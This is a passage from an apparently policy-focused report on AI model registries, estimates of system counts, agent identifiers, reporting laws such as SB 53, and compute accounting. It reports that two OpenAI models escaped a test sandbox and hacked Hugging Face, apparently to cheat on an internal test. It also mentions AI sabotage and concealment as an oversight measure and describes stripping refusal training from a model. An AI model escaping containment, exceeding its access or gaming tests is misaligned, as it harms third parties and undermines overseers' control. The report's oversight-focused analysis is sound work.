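| Country | Entries in national list | Entries in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both | Share of Tech Watch entries also in national list |
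|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |

Outside Norway, the two lists mostly name different systems. Only six of the 135 British systems that Public Sector Tech Watch had found were confirmed to be on the British national list. Das and Guha caution that an unmatched record may still describe a system that is on the other list under a different name or as part of a larger project. They had no complete list they could use to check how many matches they had missed.

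### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

In an invented example, list A has 300 systems, list B has 200, and 120 are on both. List B therefore found 120 of the 300 systems on list A, or 40%. If B is just as likely to find any other system, its 200 entries are 40% of the total:

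estimated total = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The two lists together name 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different systems, so an estimated 120 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a system no more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because famous products are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the real total is 800, made up of 200 well-known systems and 600 obscure ones:

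| | Real total | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 200 | 150 | 140 | 105 |
| Obscure | 600 | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| All | 800 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 500, but now 420 systems are missing from both lists instead of 120. Well-known systems have inflated the overlap and made the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately corrects the estimate in this example, since 150 × 140 / 105 is 200 and 150 × 60 / 15 is 600. In practice, the compiler has to guess which features make a system easy to find, such as the size of its developer or the language of its website.

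Copying between lists has the same effect. Both editions of the AI Agent Index drew on or were checked against AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products, so estimating the total from the overlap between either edition and that directory would probably give too low a number.

Lists drawn from different sources overlap less than chance would suggest, which pushes the estimate up, as do missed matches. Applied to Das and Guha's figures, the formula gives about 240 government systems in Norway, which is believable, and about 28,000 in the Netherlands, which probably isn't. The Dutch list consists almost entirely of systems already in operation, while about two fifths of Public Sector Tech Watch's entries across all countries are pilots, so the two lists may cover partly different things. The Dutch estimate also rests on only nine confirmed matches, so finding nine more would halve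 it.

An overview's owner could still use the method cheaply by paying a second team to search one country or one kind of system without seeing the first team's list. If the second team keeps finding systems that the first one missed, the list is far from complete. Finding almost none is weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete, because both teams may have missed the same obscure systems. Comparing public lists also won't reveal models that developers keep private.

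## What each entry in a registry should say

The owner of a registry has to decide what to record about each model. A long form takes developers time to fill in and collects secrets that could leak, while a short one may leave out what readers need. Three published proposals make this tradeoff differently.

### Three proposals compared

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, propose the shortest entry. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the weights or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

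McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, expand this into an eleven-part form. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggest a voluntary pilot in which developers send the government a "training run report" and add to it as work on the model proceeds. A policy manager and two experts could run the pilot. The proposal was a considerable change from two years earlier, when Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to seek no more access than an ordinary customer gets.

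| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | Mulani and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When to report | Before deployment | Before public release, then twice a year | Before, during and after training, and after release |
| Size and design | Size and training methods | Number of parameters, within 10%; outline of the architecture | Not included |
| Training data | A description | Amount, within 5%, and types | Not included |
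| Computing power | Not a separate item | Operations used, within 10%; total capacity | Operations, training time, chips and their location |
| Abilities | Known capabilities | Results of tests the developer has run | Every test run, the results and the scale of the effort |
| Security and safeguards | Not included | Security measures; monitoring after release | Safeguards in place during tests |
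| Who may read it | Government | Approved officials; the public can check whether a model is registered | A small government team |

Developers will probably object mainly that a registry would expose trade secrets. All three proposals answer this mostly by keeping the information inside government. McKernon and colleagues also leave out some of the most valuable details. They would accept an outline of the architecture too rough for a competitor to copy, and would not initially ask where the training data came from. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials see full reports, and would agree with developers in advance on who else could receive each piece of information.

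Proposals differ on whether a registry should record where a developer's data centres are. McKernon and colleagues would leave locations out because a leak could help saboteurs or spies. They cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office as an example of how badly governments can guard sensitive data. Mulani and Whittlestone do ask for locations, which would help inspectors search for unlisted models. Governments could reasonably keep locations in a separate file with tighter security.

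To limit the burden on developers, Hadfield and colleagues would register only large models and attach no other duties to registration. Mulani and Whittlestone would have developers report to a single body. McKernon and colleagues ask mainly for information that developers already have, and let them group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or certain dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name.

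This rule saves work but could miss important changes. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was much better at research-level mathematics than its predecessor. Mathematics is not among the dangerous abilities that McKernon and colleagues list, so the registry would have recorded only a new name unless Anthropic had also increased the model's size, compute or data by a fifth.

McKernon and colleagues rely on size, compute and data because they thought in 2024 that ability tests were too weak to use as thresholds, and they expected to replace these measures as tests improved. Compute has since become a worse guide to ability. A form built around test results would therefore be more informative, and it would require companies to disclose fewer trade secrets. Detailed test results could help an attacker choose a model, but a registry could publish the overall score and restrict access to the details.

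McKernon and colleagues count less public scrutiny as an advantage of a private registry, since the registry would be quicker to set up. But outsiders would be unable to correct mistakes in it, and the biological weapons reports show that officials may not read confidential entries.

None of the three proposals has a field for the harness, the price or the different classes of user. McKernon and colleagues mention a model's revenue and major clients only as optional additions. An official using any of these forms could easily have recorded Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model with one set of abilities.

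### What officials wrote in Canada's register

Canada's federal government published its first register of the AI systems it uses in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for the system's name, description, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources and results. Other fields cover its developer, its vendor and any collections of personal information it uses.

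These fields show that departments developed about 43% of the systems themselves and got 38% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 86% of all the systems are for government staff. At the time, 44% were still in development and 39% were in use.

The entries contain much less about how well the systems work or what staff do with the results. Almost a quarter do not specify data practices. Many describe tasks such as summarizing or classifying documents without mentioning that the system could make mistakes. Few explain how staff learn to use a system or recognize its errors.

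One entry covers a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But readers learn almost nothing about how officers review its matches, and can't tell whether a match requires officers to search someone or is only a hint.

The choice of fields also affects what readers notice. The most common answers in the "capabilities" field include natural language processing, large language models and generative AI. These are techniques, so a reader still doesn't know what the system can do. The results listed are often only hoped for. The entry for a tool called ProteBee, for example, gives the aim of cutting processing time by at least half. Das and colleagues argue that the register as a whole makes AI look like "reliable tooling" instead of a source of decisions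 that people might want to challenge.

A system can also seem to be missing because outsiders know it by another name. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it. No entry has that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently. A field for other names would have settled this, and would also make lists easier to compare.

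Some of this criticism concerns purposes the register was not built for. The government wanted to reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently, and knowing that another department already has a translation tool helps with that. Das and colleagues also studied only the text of the entries, so staff may have been trained even where an entry doesn't mention it. Still, officials mostly wrote about what the form had fields for. A registry meant to record errors or test conditions should have a separate field for each and accept "not tested" as an answer.

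### Eight fields for a useful entry

| Field | What to record | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and parent | Version, other names, release date, the model it came from | Developer, or whoever modified it | Compare weights; for closed models, repeat fixed questions and look for changed answers |
| Developer and host | Legal names, emergency contact, who runs the model | Developer and each host | Company registers; hosts' own lists of models |
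| Access | Who can use it, at what price, and whether anyone can download the weights | Host | Try to sign up, buy or download it |
| Tools | Tools, permissions, harness, how long it works without approval | Whoever built the system | Run it in a test account and log what it does |
| Tested abilities | Task, score, date, tester, harness, token budget, whether safeguards were on | Developer or outside tester | Have another tester repeat a sample |
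| Safeguards | What each one blocks, for whom it is off, how long it took to defeat | Developer and host | Timed attempts to defeat it |
| Known uses | Number of users, main uses, incidents | Hosts; often nobody for private copies | Audit a sample of usage records; compare with surveys and incident reports |
| Updates | Dates of the last change and last check, and the next deadline | Developer and registry owner | Compare with release notes and price lists |

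The first field should name the parent model, so that a registry owner who learns of a flaw in one model can immediately find every listed system that uses it. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a registry of agents, draws on existing registries of software packages, where each entry must list the other packages it depends on. The paper also recommends recording when a publisher withdraws something. The registry owner should keep the entry for a withdrawn model, since copies may still be running and investigators may need the entry after an incident.

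An entry should name the developer and the host separately, because the developer knows how it trained the model and the host sees how customers use it. One open-weight model may have dozens of hosts, each with its own safeguards and prices.

A test score needs more detail than any other field because it depends so much on the harness and the token budget. Mulani and Whittlestone come closest to addressing this by asking for the size and scope of the testing effort. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they worry that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities, and they suggest that the government might offer some protection from liability. Marking abilities as "not tested" would also help, because readers could see when a developer hadn't looked for them.

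Readers also need to know whether anybody has checked a claim. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. An AI registry could mislead readers in the same way if claims looked official just because they were listed, so it should mark each field as declared, checked or unknown.

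McKernon and colleagues would have developers review their entries twice a year. They considered the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department had proposed in 2024 and thought these would put constant pressure on developers for little extra information. But a calendar deadline alone is too slow for a product that changes as often as Fable did in 2026. An entry should change within a few days if any of these things happen:

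- the developer changes the weights, or someone releases or steals them
- a new class of user gets access, or the host removes a safeguard
- a system gets new tools or permission to work longer without approval
- the price falls by half
- a tester finds a new ability or a way round a safeguard
- the system is involved in a serious incident

This could be less work than quarterly reports, since most events change only one or two fields. The twice-yearly review would then catch anything the developer had forgotten.

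### A sample entry

The model, companies and figures in this entry are all invented.

| Field | Entry for Ostrel 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 2.0, released September 14, 2026; no other names | Checked against the weights |
| Parent | None; trained from scratch | Declared |
| Developer | Bellwick AI, Dublin | Checked |
| Hosts | Bellwick and three cloud companies | Checked; private copies unknown |
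| Access | Anyone can download the weights; hosts charge $0.60 per million tokens | Checked November 30 |
| Tools | None | Checked |
| Hacking ability | Solved 31 of 100 tasks on September 28, with ten million tokens per task and a simple harness; refusals removed | Checked by a government tester |
| Biology ability | Not tested | Unknown |
| Safeguards | Trained to refuse harmful requests; a tester removed this training from a downloaded copy in three hours | Checked October 2 |
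| Known uses | 2.1 million people a month through hosts, mainly for writing and coding | Declared; private copies unknown |
| Known descendants | 214, of which six have been tested; none beats 31 on hacking | Search of November 30 |
| Next review | March 14, 2027, or after any listed event | |

The entry omits the model's parameter count, training compute and architecture. A registry might collect the compute figure for other reasons, such as forecasting, but someone deciding whether to warn hospitals about Ostrel 2 would not need it. That person would care more about the missing biology test and the three hours it took to remove the model's refusals.

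### When someone fine-tunes the model and adds tools

Suppose that in December an invented company, Sallow Security, trains a copy of Ostrel 2 further on examples of software attacks and publishes the result as Sallow 1. The company then gives Sallow 1 a web browser, a network scanner and a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs), and calls the resulting system Sallow Agent. Sallow 1 needs its own entry as a new model version because its weights differ from those of Ostrel 2. Sallow Agent uses the same weights as Sallow 1 but needs its own entry as a system because the tools change what it can do.

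| Field | Ostrel 2 | Sallow 1 | Sallow Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | None | Ostrel 2 | Sallow 1 |
| Responsible company | Bellwick | Sallow | Sallow |
| Access | Anyone can download it | Anyone can download it | 60 vetted customers |
| Tools | None | None | Browser, network scanner, debugger; up to eight hours without approval |
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | 31 | 38 | 57 |
| Biology ability | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
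| Safeguards | Refusals, easily removed | None | Sallow vets customers and logs their use |
| Known uses | Writing and coding | 900 downloads, uses unknown | Testing customers' own networks |

If Ostrel 2, Sallow 1 and Sallow Agent all cost $0.60 per million tokens to run, a full test of 100 tasks at ten million tokens each costs $600 per system. That averages about $19 per solved task for Ostrel 2, $16 for Sallow 1 and $11 for Sallow Agent.

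The 20% rule from McKernon and colleagues does not work well here, even if Bellwick had made both changes itself. Fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the model's size, compute or data. The hacking score rises from 31 to 38, an increase of 23% or seven percentage points, and McKernon and colleagues don't specify which measure the rule uses. The score of 57 would pass the 20% threshold on either measure, but most of that gain comes from tools, and their registry has entries only for models.

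Sallow 1's entry should list only scores from tests of Sallow 1 itself. If nobody had tested it, the entry should read "not tested", because copying its parent's 31 would hide the change that matters.

The entry for Ostrel 2 must also change, although Bellwick has done nothing. Its list of descendants should now give 57 as the best hacking score and link to Sallow Agent. Anyone can download Ostrel 2, so a reader who sees only the score of 31 would underestimate what people can do with it. Bellwick may object that this makes its model look more dangerous than it is, and the registry should make clear that the higher score belongs to a different system. If Sallow never reports its work, the registry owner can learn of it only through the kind of search described in the previous section.

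### Identifying agents while they run

Sallow Agent could be running for all 60 customers at once. If one copy attacks a hospital, the system's registry entry will help investigators understand what it can do but won't show which customer started that copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. The paper compares this to identifying a plane by its tail number rather than just as a Boeing 747.

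Their identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. For the invented agent it might be "sallow-agent-1:48213". The first part could point to the registry entry, and the second to the records of the company running the agent. Each new session gets a new instance number. Changing the underlying model, including by fine-tuning, creates a new system identifier that links to the old one. A registry would need to list only the system identifiers, because there would be far too many instances.

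If an agent starts other agents, Chan and colleagues would link their identifiers too. In one of their scenarios, someone tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates several more agents through different companies to make the calls. The telephone service records each caller's identifier. When victims complain, police follow the links back to the original agent, and the company running it helps them find the person responsible. Police might find that person without identifiers by tracing internet addresses, but it would probably take longer.

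An identifier is useful only if others can't forge it. Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures, which let the recipient confirm who issued an identifier and that nobody has altered it. Someone could still steal a genuine identifier and attach it to a different agent, so the signature also has to cover the agent's messages. Only one agent in the latest AI Agent Index did anything like this.

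The biggest gap is agents that people run on their own computers, because no company issues identifiers for them. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could do so, much as Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Scammers would have no reason to use it unless telephone companies, banks and other services required an identifier. Identifiers could also compromise privacy, since anyone who collected enough of them could follow a person's agent from site to site. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, and think any requirements should focus on actions such as making large payments and contacting people.

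Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would look for ways to trace an agent's actions to the person who authorized it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) noted in November that the paper had received more than 600 formal responses. That month the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, took on the Agent Name Service, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). This draft standard ties an agent to a web domain and records its registration in a log that others can check. It could show that an agent belongs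 to a particular company's domain, but not what the agent can do.

China's plans are closer to a full registry of agents. Guidelines issued in May 2026 call for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment, protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If developers write the capability declarations themselves, users will still need independent test results to know whether an agent can do more than declared.

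## Getting information that only developers hold

Most of the methods described so far depend on something publicly available, such as a download page, a price list or a paid account, so they miss many of the strongest models, which developers still use only internally.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the internal version can also do more than the released one. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a released model, so regulators learn something about it even if the developer tells them nothing, but they don't have this help with an internal model.

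### Who knew about the weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical flaws that had always existed and were no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms.

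| When | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months"; exact dates withheld | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses, and that their models could help find them |
| "Promptly" afterwards; exact date withheld | US government | The weaknesses |
| By early December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | That the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in use |
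| December 2 | The public | That unnamed American companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography |
| December 5 | The public | Which companies, that they were testing unreleased models, and that the newer US standards were unaffected |
| Not yet | The public | Which algorithms, which models, how they did it and when |

The British agency learned of the discovery from the US government, according to a December 2026 report by the news site The Record.

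The first public warnings were confusing. On December 2 three federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, because a flaw may endanger state secrets over several years without being of immediate use to ordinary criminals, but few readers could have worked that out at the time. People who own bitcoin still don't know whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects it.

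The companies had good reasons for secrecy. Naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and replacing cryptography takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move to the newer standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, some adversary may already have made them, so delay also puts defenders who don't know about them at risk.

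An overview could have recorded the discovery without exposing the flaws. A restricted entry would need to list only the developer, the date of the test, the general ability and the officials who knew. The dates would show how far internal models are ahead of public ones, but the companies are withholding them, so outsiders can't work out that lead or how much time "promptly" meant.

The companies mention no legal duty to tell the government. Several laws now require developers to report on their models, but probably none of these laws would have revealed this discovery as quickly.

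### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | That the model exists, within two weeks; risk assessments; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A list of covered models; summaries of training data |
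| EU AI Act: high-risk database | Providers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit | Provider, purpose, short description, countries of use | A database run by the Commission | Most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control |
| China: algorithm filings | Online services whose algorithms can sway public opinion | Type of algorithm, its use, a self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Name, company and a short description |
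| China: generative AI filings | Generative AI services for the Chinese public that can sway opinion | A security assessment | The same agency, through its local offices | A list of approved services |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; release reports; summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | The framework and release reports |
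| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if they operate in New York | Much the same, plus registration every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework and release reports |

The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it probably covers many more models.

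The EU's database of high-risk AI systems covers systems based more on how they are used than on what they can do, so it would include a tool an employer uses to sort job applications but probably not a much stronger model that only helps its developer write software. Companies were supposed to start registering in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027.

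China's filings cover services for the public. The rules on generative AI exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to people in China, which includes internal deployment. The Cyberspace Administration had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and at that pace the total is probably much higher now. The number of approvals is a poor measure of how many strong models China has, because many of the services are small products for a single industry.

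SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, which adds a yearly independent audit (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

The US government tried to set up a national reporting system before any of these states did. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations that included how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. A later section covers the current federal approach, including pre-release testing and Executive Order 14409.

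None of the current laws fits the cryptography case well. The EU would get a detailed report on a model when the developer put it on the market, but these models were unreleased. Finding a mathematical flaw during a planned test is probably not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and nobody lost control of a model. The companies might have mentioned the discovery in their summaries of risks from internal use, but they would normally send these only every three months. California keeps the summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

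### How California's law has worked

SB 53 requires three main kinds of information from developers. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that developers that already include this information in their model documentation don't have to write a separate report. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

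The law's first big test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the law, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

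That threshold is too high for an overview. The incident was strong evidence about what unreleased models could do, and would have been just as strong if OpenAI had not disclosed it. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets into a computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would report more minor incidents, but an official could sort a few hundred short forms much more easily than discover one unreported break-in.

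OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and testing their models. One expert suggested that this might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the extra security harder to afford. This is a reason to start with the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does already.

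Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could notice that an assessment was missing, but it would have had no way to tell whether a published one was accurate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had predicted this weakness. It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

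California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack. A subpoena can produce far more detail than a summary. However, officials have to know that something happened before they can ask about it, and much of what they obtain may stay sealed for years.

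*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is the fullest study of the law so far. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in a field that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. The study treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

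I find this a fair assessment of a law in its first year, but it leaves most of the "verify" part for later. One of the study's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That gave the group unusual expertise and some interest in the outcome.

The public can't yet tell how many reports the law has produced, because incident reports and summaries of internal use are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The security company ObjectSecurity notes that the state must start publishing yearly anonymous summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027. If the first summary shows almost no incidents after a year like 2026, the reporting threshold is probably too high.

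California may change the law before then. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also get the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, but Newsom had already signed bills to create a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

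### Why internal models can escape the laws

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

The first is unclear scope. California and New York both require developers to assess a model before they "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. European law is also unclear. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places one on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that building a model into an internal system usually counts, because the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use. That reading seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

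SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is also a problem. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach it. If the law counts operations as Kaplan does, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model, and so would an internal model trained with the same number of operations.

The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is timing. A developer can change an internal model every day, since no customers depend on a stable version. The laws let developers decide which changes are big enough to report. Suppose a company improves an internal model every week for 12 weeks, and each update raises its score on some test by 3%. No single update looks important, but together they raise the score by about 43% (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43). A regulator could fix this by having developers compare each version with the last one they reported rather than with the previous version.

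The third gap is that regulators may not know what to ask for. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and weights from any covered developer. But officials would first have to know that a developer was covered, which depends on facts that only the developer has. New York partly solves this by making developers register. Officials will know from the register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use internally or how capable those models are.

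Even the quarterly reports on internal use are only summaries. Neither state requires developers to submit the underlying test data or has a way to check that the reports are accurate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit detailed results before a drug goes on sale.

Wider duties could lead developers to spend a lot of time reporting on versions they discard after a day. The same internal model may be doing useful work and helping to improve itself, so a strict rule about "use" could also cover ordinary experiments. A short list of internal models that staff have used for more than, say, 30 days would avoid most of this reporting. Officials would miss the newest versions but still learn far more than they can now.

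### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Of the ways developers use their models internally, AI research matters most for forecasting. If a developer's models help build better models, the developer's AI capabilities may start to improve faster, making last year's pace a poor guide to next year's. Public test scores give only a rough idea of how much models are helping, because real research involves vaguer goals and longer projects than the tests do.

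*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Some are experiments, such as testing whether AI systems do better at research tasks alone or with people. Others come from staff surveys or company records. The table shows six that would be especially useful for an overview. None is reliable alone, so the table also gives an alternative explanation for each.

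| Measure | What it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power that goes to running models internally | AI systems are doing more of the research | Staff are running more safety tests, or using models wastefully |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing researchers | Chips cost more, or training runs have grown |
| How researchers spend their time | People have moved from writing code to checking it | A new project needs different work |
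| AI's part in major decisions, such as what to train next | People are handing over control | Staff define "part" differently |
| Actions that AI systems can take without approval | AI systems have more independence | The company has written down rules it already followed |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Models need closer supervision | The company has got better at detecting them |

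Chan and colleagues are also interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. If AI systems take part in more major decisions while the defects in their work also increase, that suggests people are not supervising the systems enough. Either change alone might be harmless.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest this for AI's part in major decisions, attempts at sabotage, and the two measures of computing. Outsiders can start by using public sources to estimate, for example, how many researchers each company has and how it divides its computing power.

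In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is striking even if the exact figure is wrong. But Anthropic's own models rated the work, and another company could get a very different number by defining "led" differently.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the same research would take 74% of the time, so Anthropic would be working about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to supervise it, or larger, if Claude made the other 74% easier. To find out, Anthropic would need to measure how quickly it finishes comparable projects, as well as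 who leads them.

ARI proposed disclosure of this kind of research in October 2026, and California's November recommendations also call for transparency about it. Either would work better if all companies used the same definition. Until they do, changes within a company are probably more informative than comparisons between companies.

### What computing records can show

Some developers won't report, and others will report inaccurately. One way to check is to look at the hardware they use. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many, and for how long. Chip makers and customs offices know who bought or imported the most advanced chips. Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with hacking.

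An inspector could use these records much as the IAEA uses nuclear accounts. In an invented example, cloud companies report that a developer used 100 million chip-hours in three months. The developer says that it spent 35 million on training its listed models, 45 million on serving customers, and 15 million on experiments and internal use. That leaves 5 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for

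5,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

A 5% discrepancy could therefore conceal the training of a model a little below the EU's threshold. It could also come from idle time or bad bookkeeping, and the inspector would need the company's logs to identify the cause. A developer could evade the check more simply by describing a secret training run as experiments.

The records show roughly the largest model a company could have trained, but not what any model can do. Cloud records would not have revealed the weaknesses in cryptography, because running a model to break codes can look much the same as running it to write emails. Cloud records also leave out companies that own their data centres, including several of the biggest developers. Records of chip sales cover those companies, but may not list smuggled and resold chips under their real owner.

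Cloud companies may also object for commercial reasons, because their customers don't want competitors or governments to know how they use the chips. Reporting only the total for each large customer would protect most of this information but would make the records less useful.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no hardware record contains, such as a model missing from the official list, a bad test result that managers left out, or a summary that misled a regulator. An employee in California who reports such things also takes a much smaller risk than the defectors from Iraq and the Soviet Union did.

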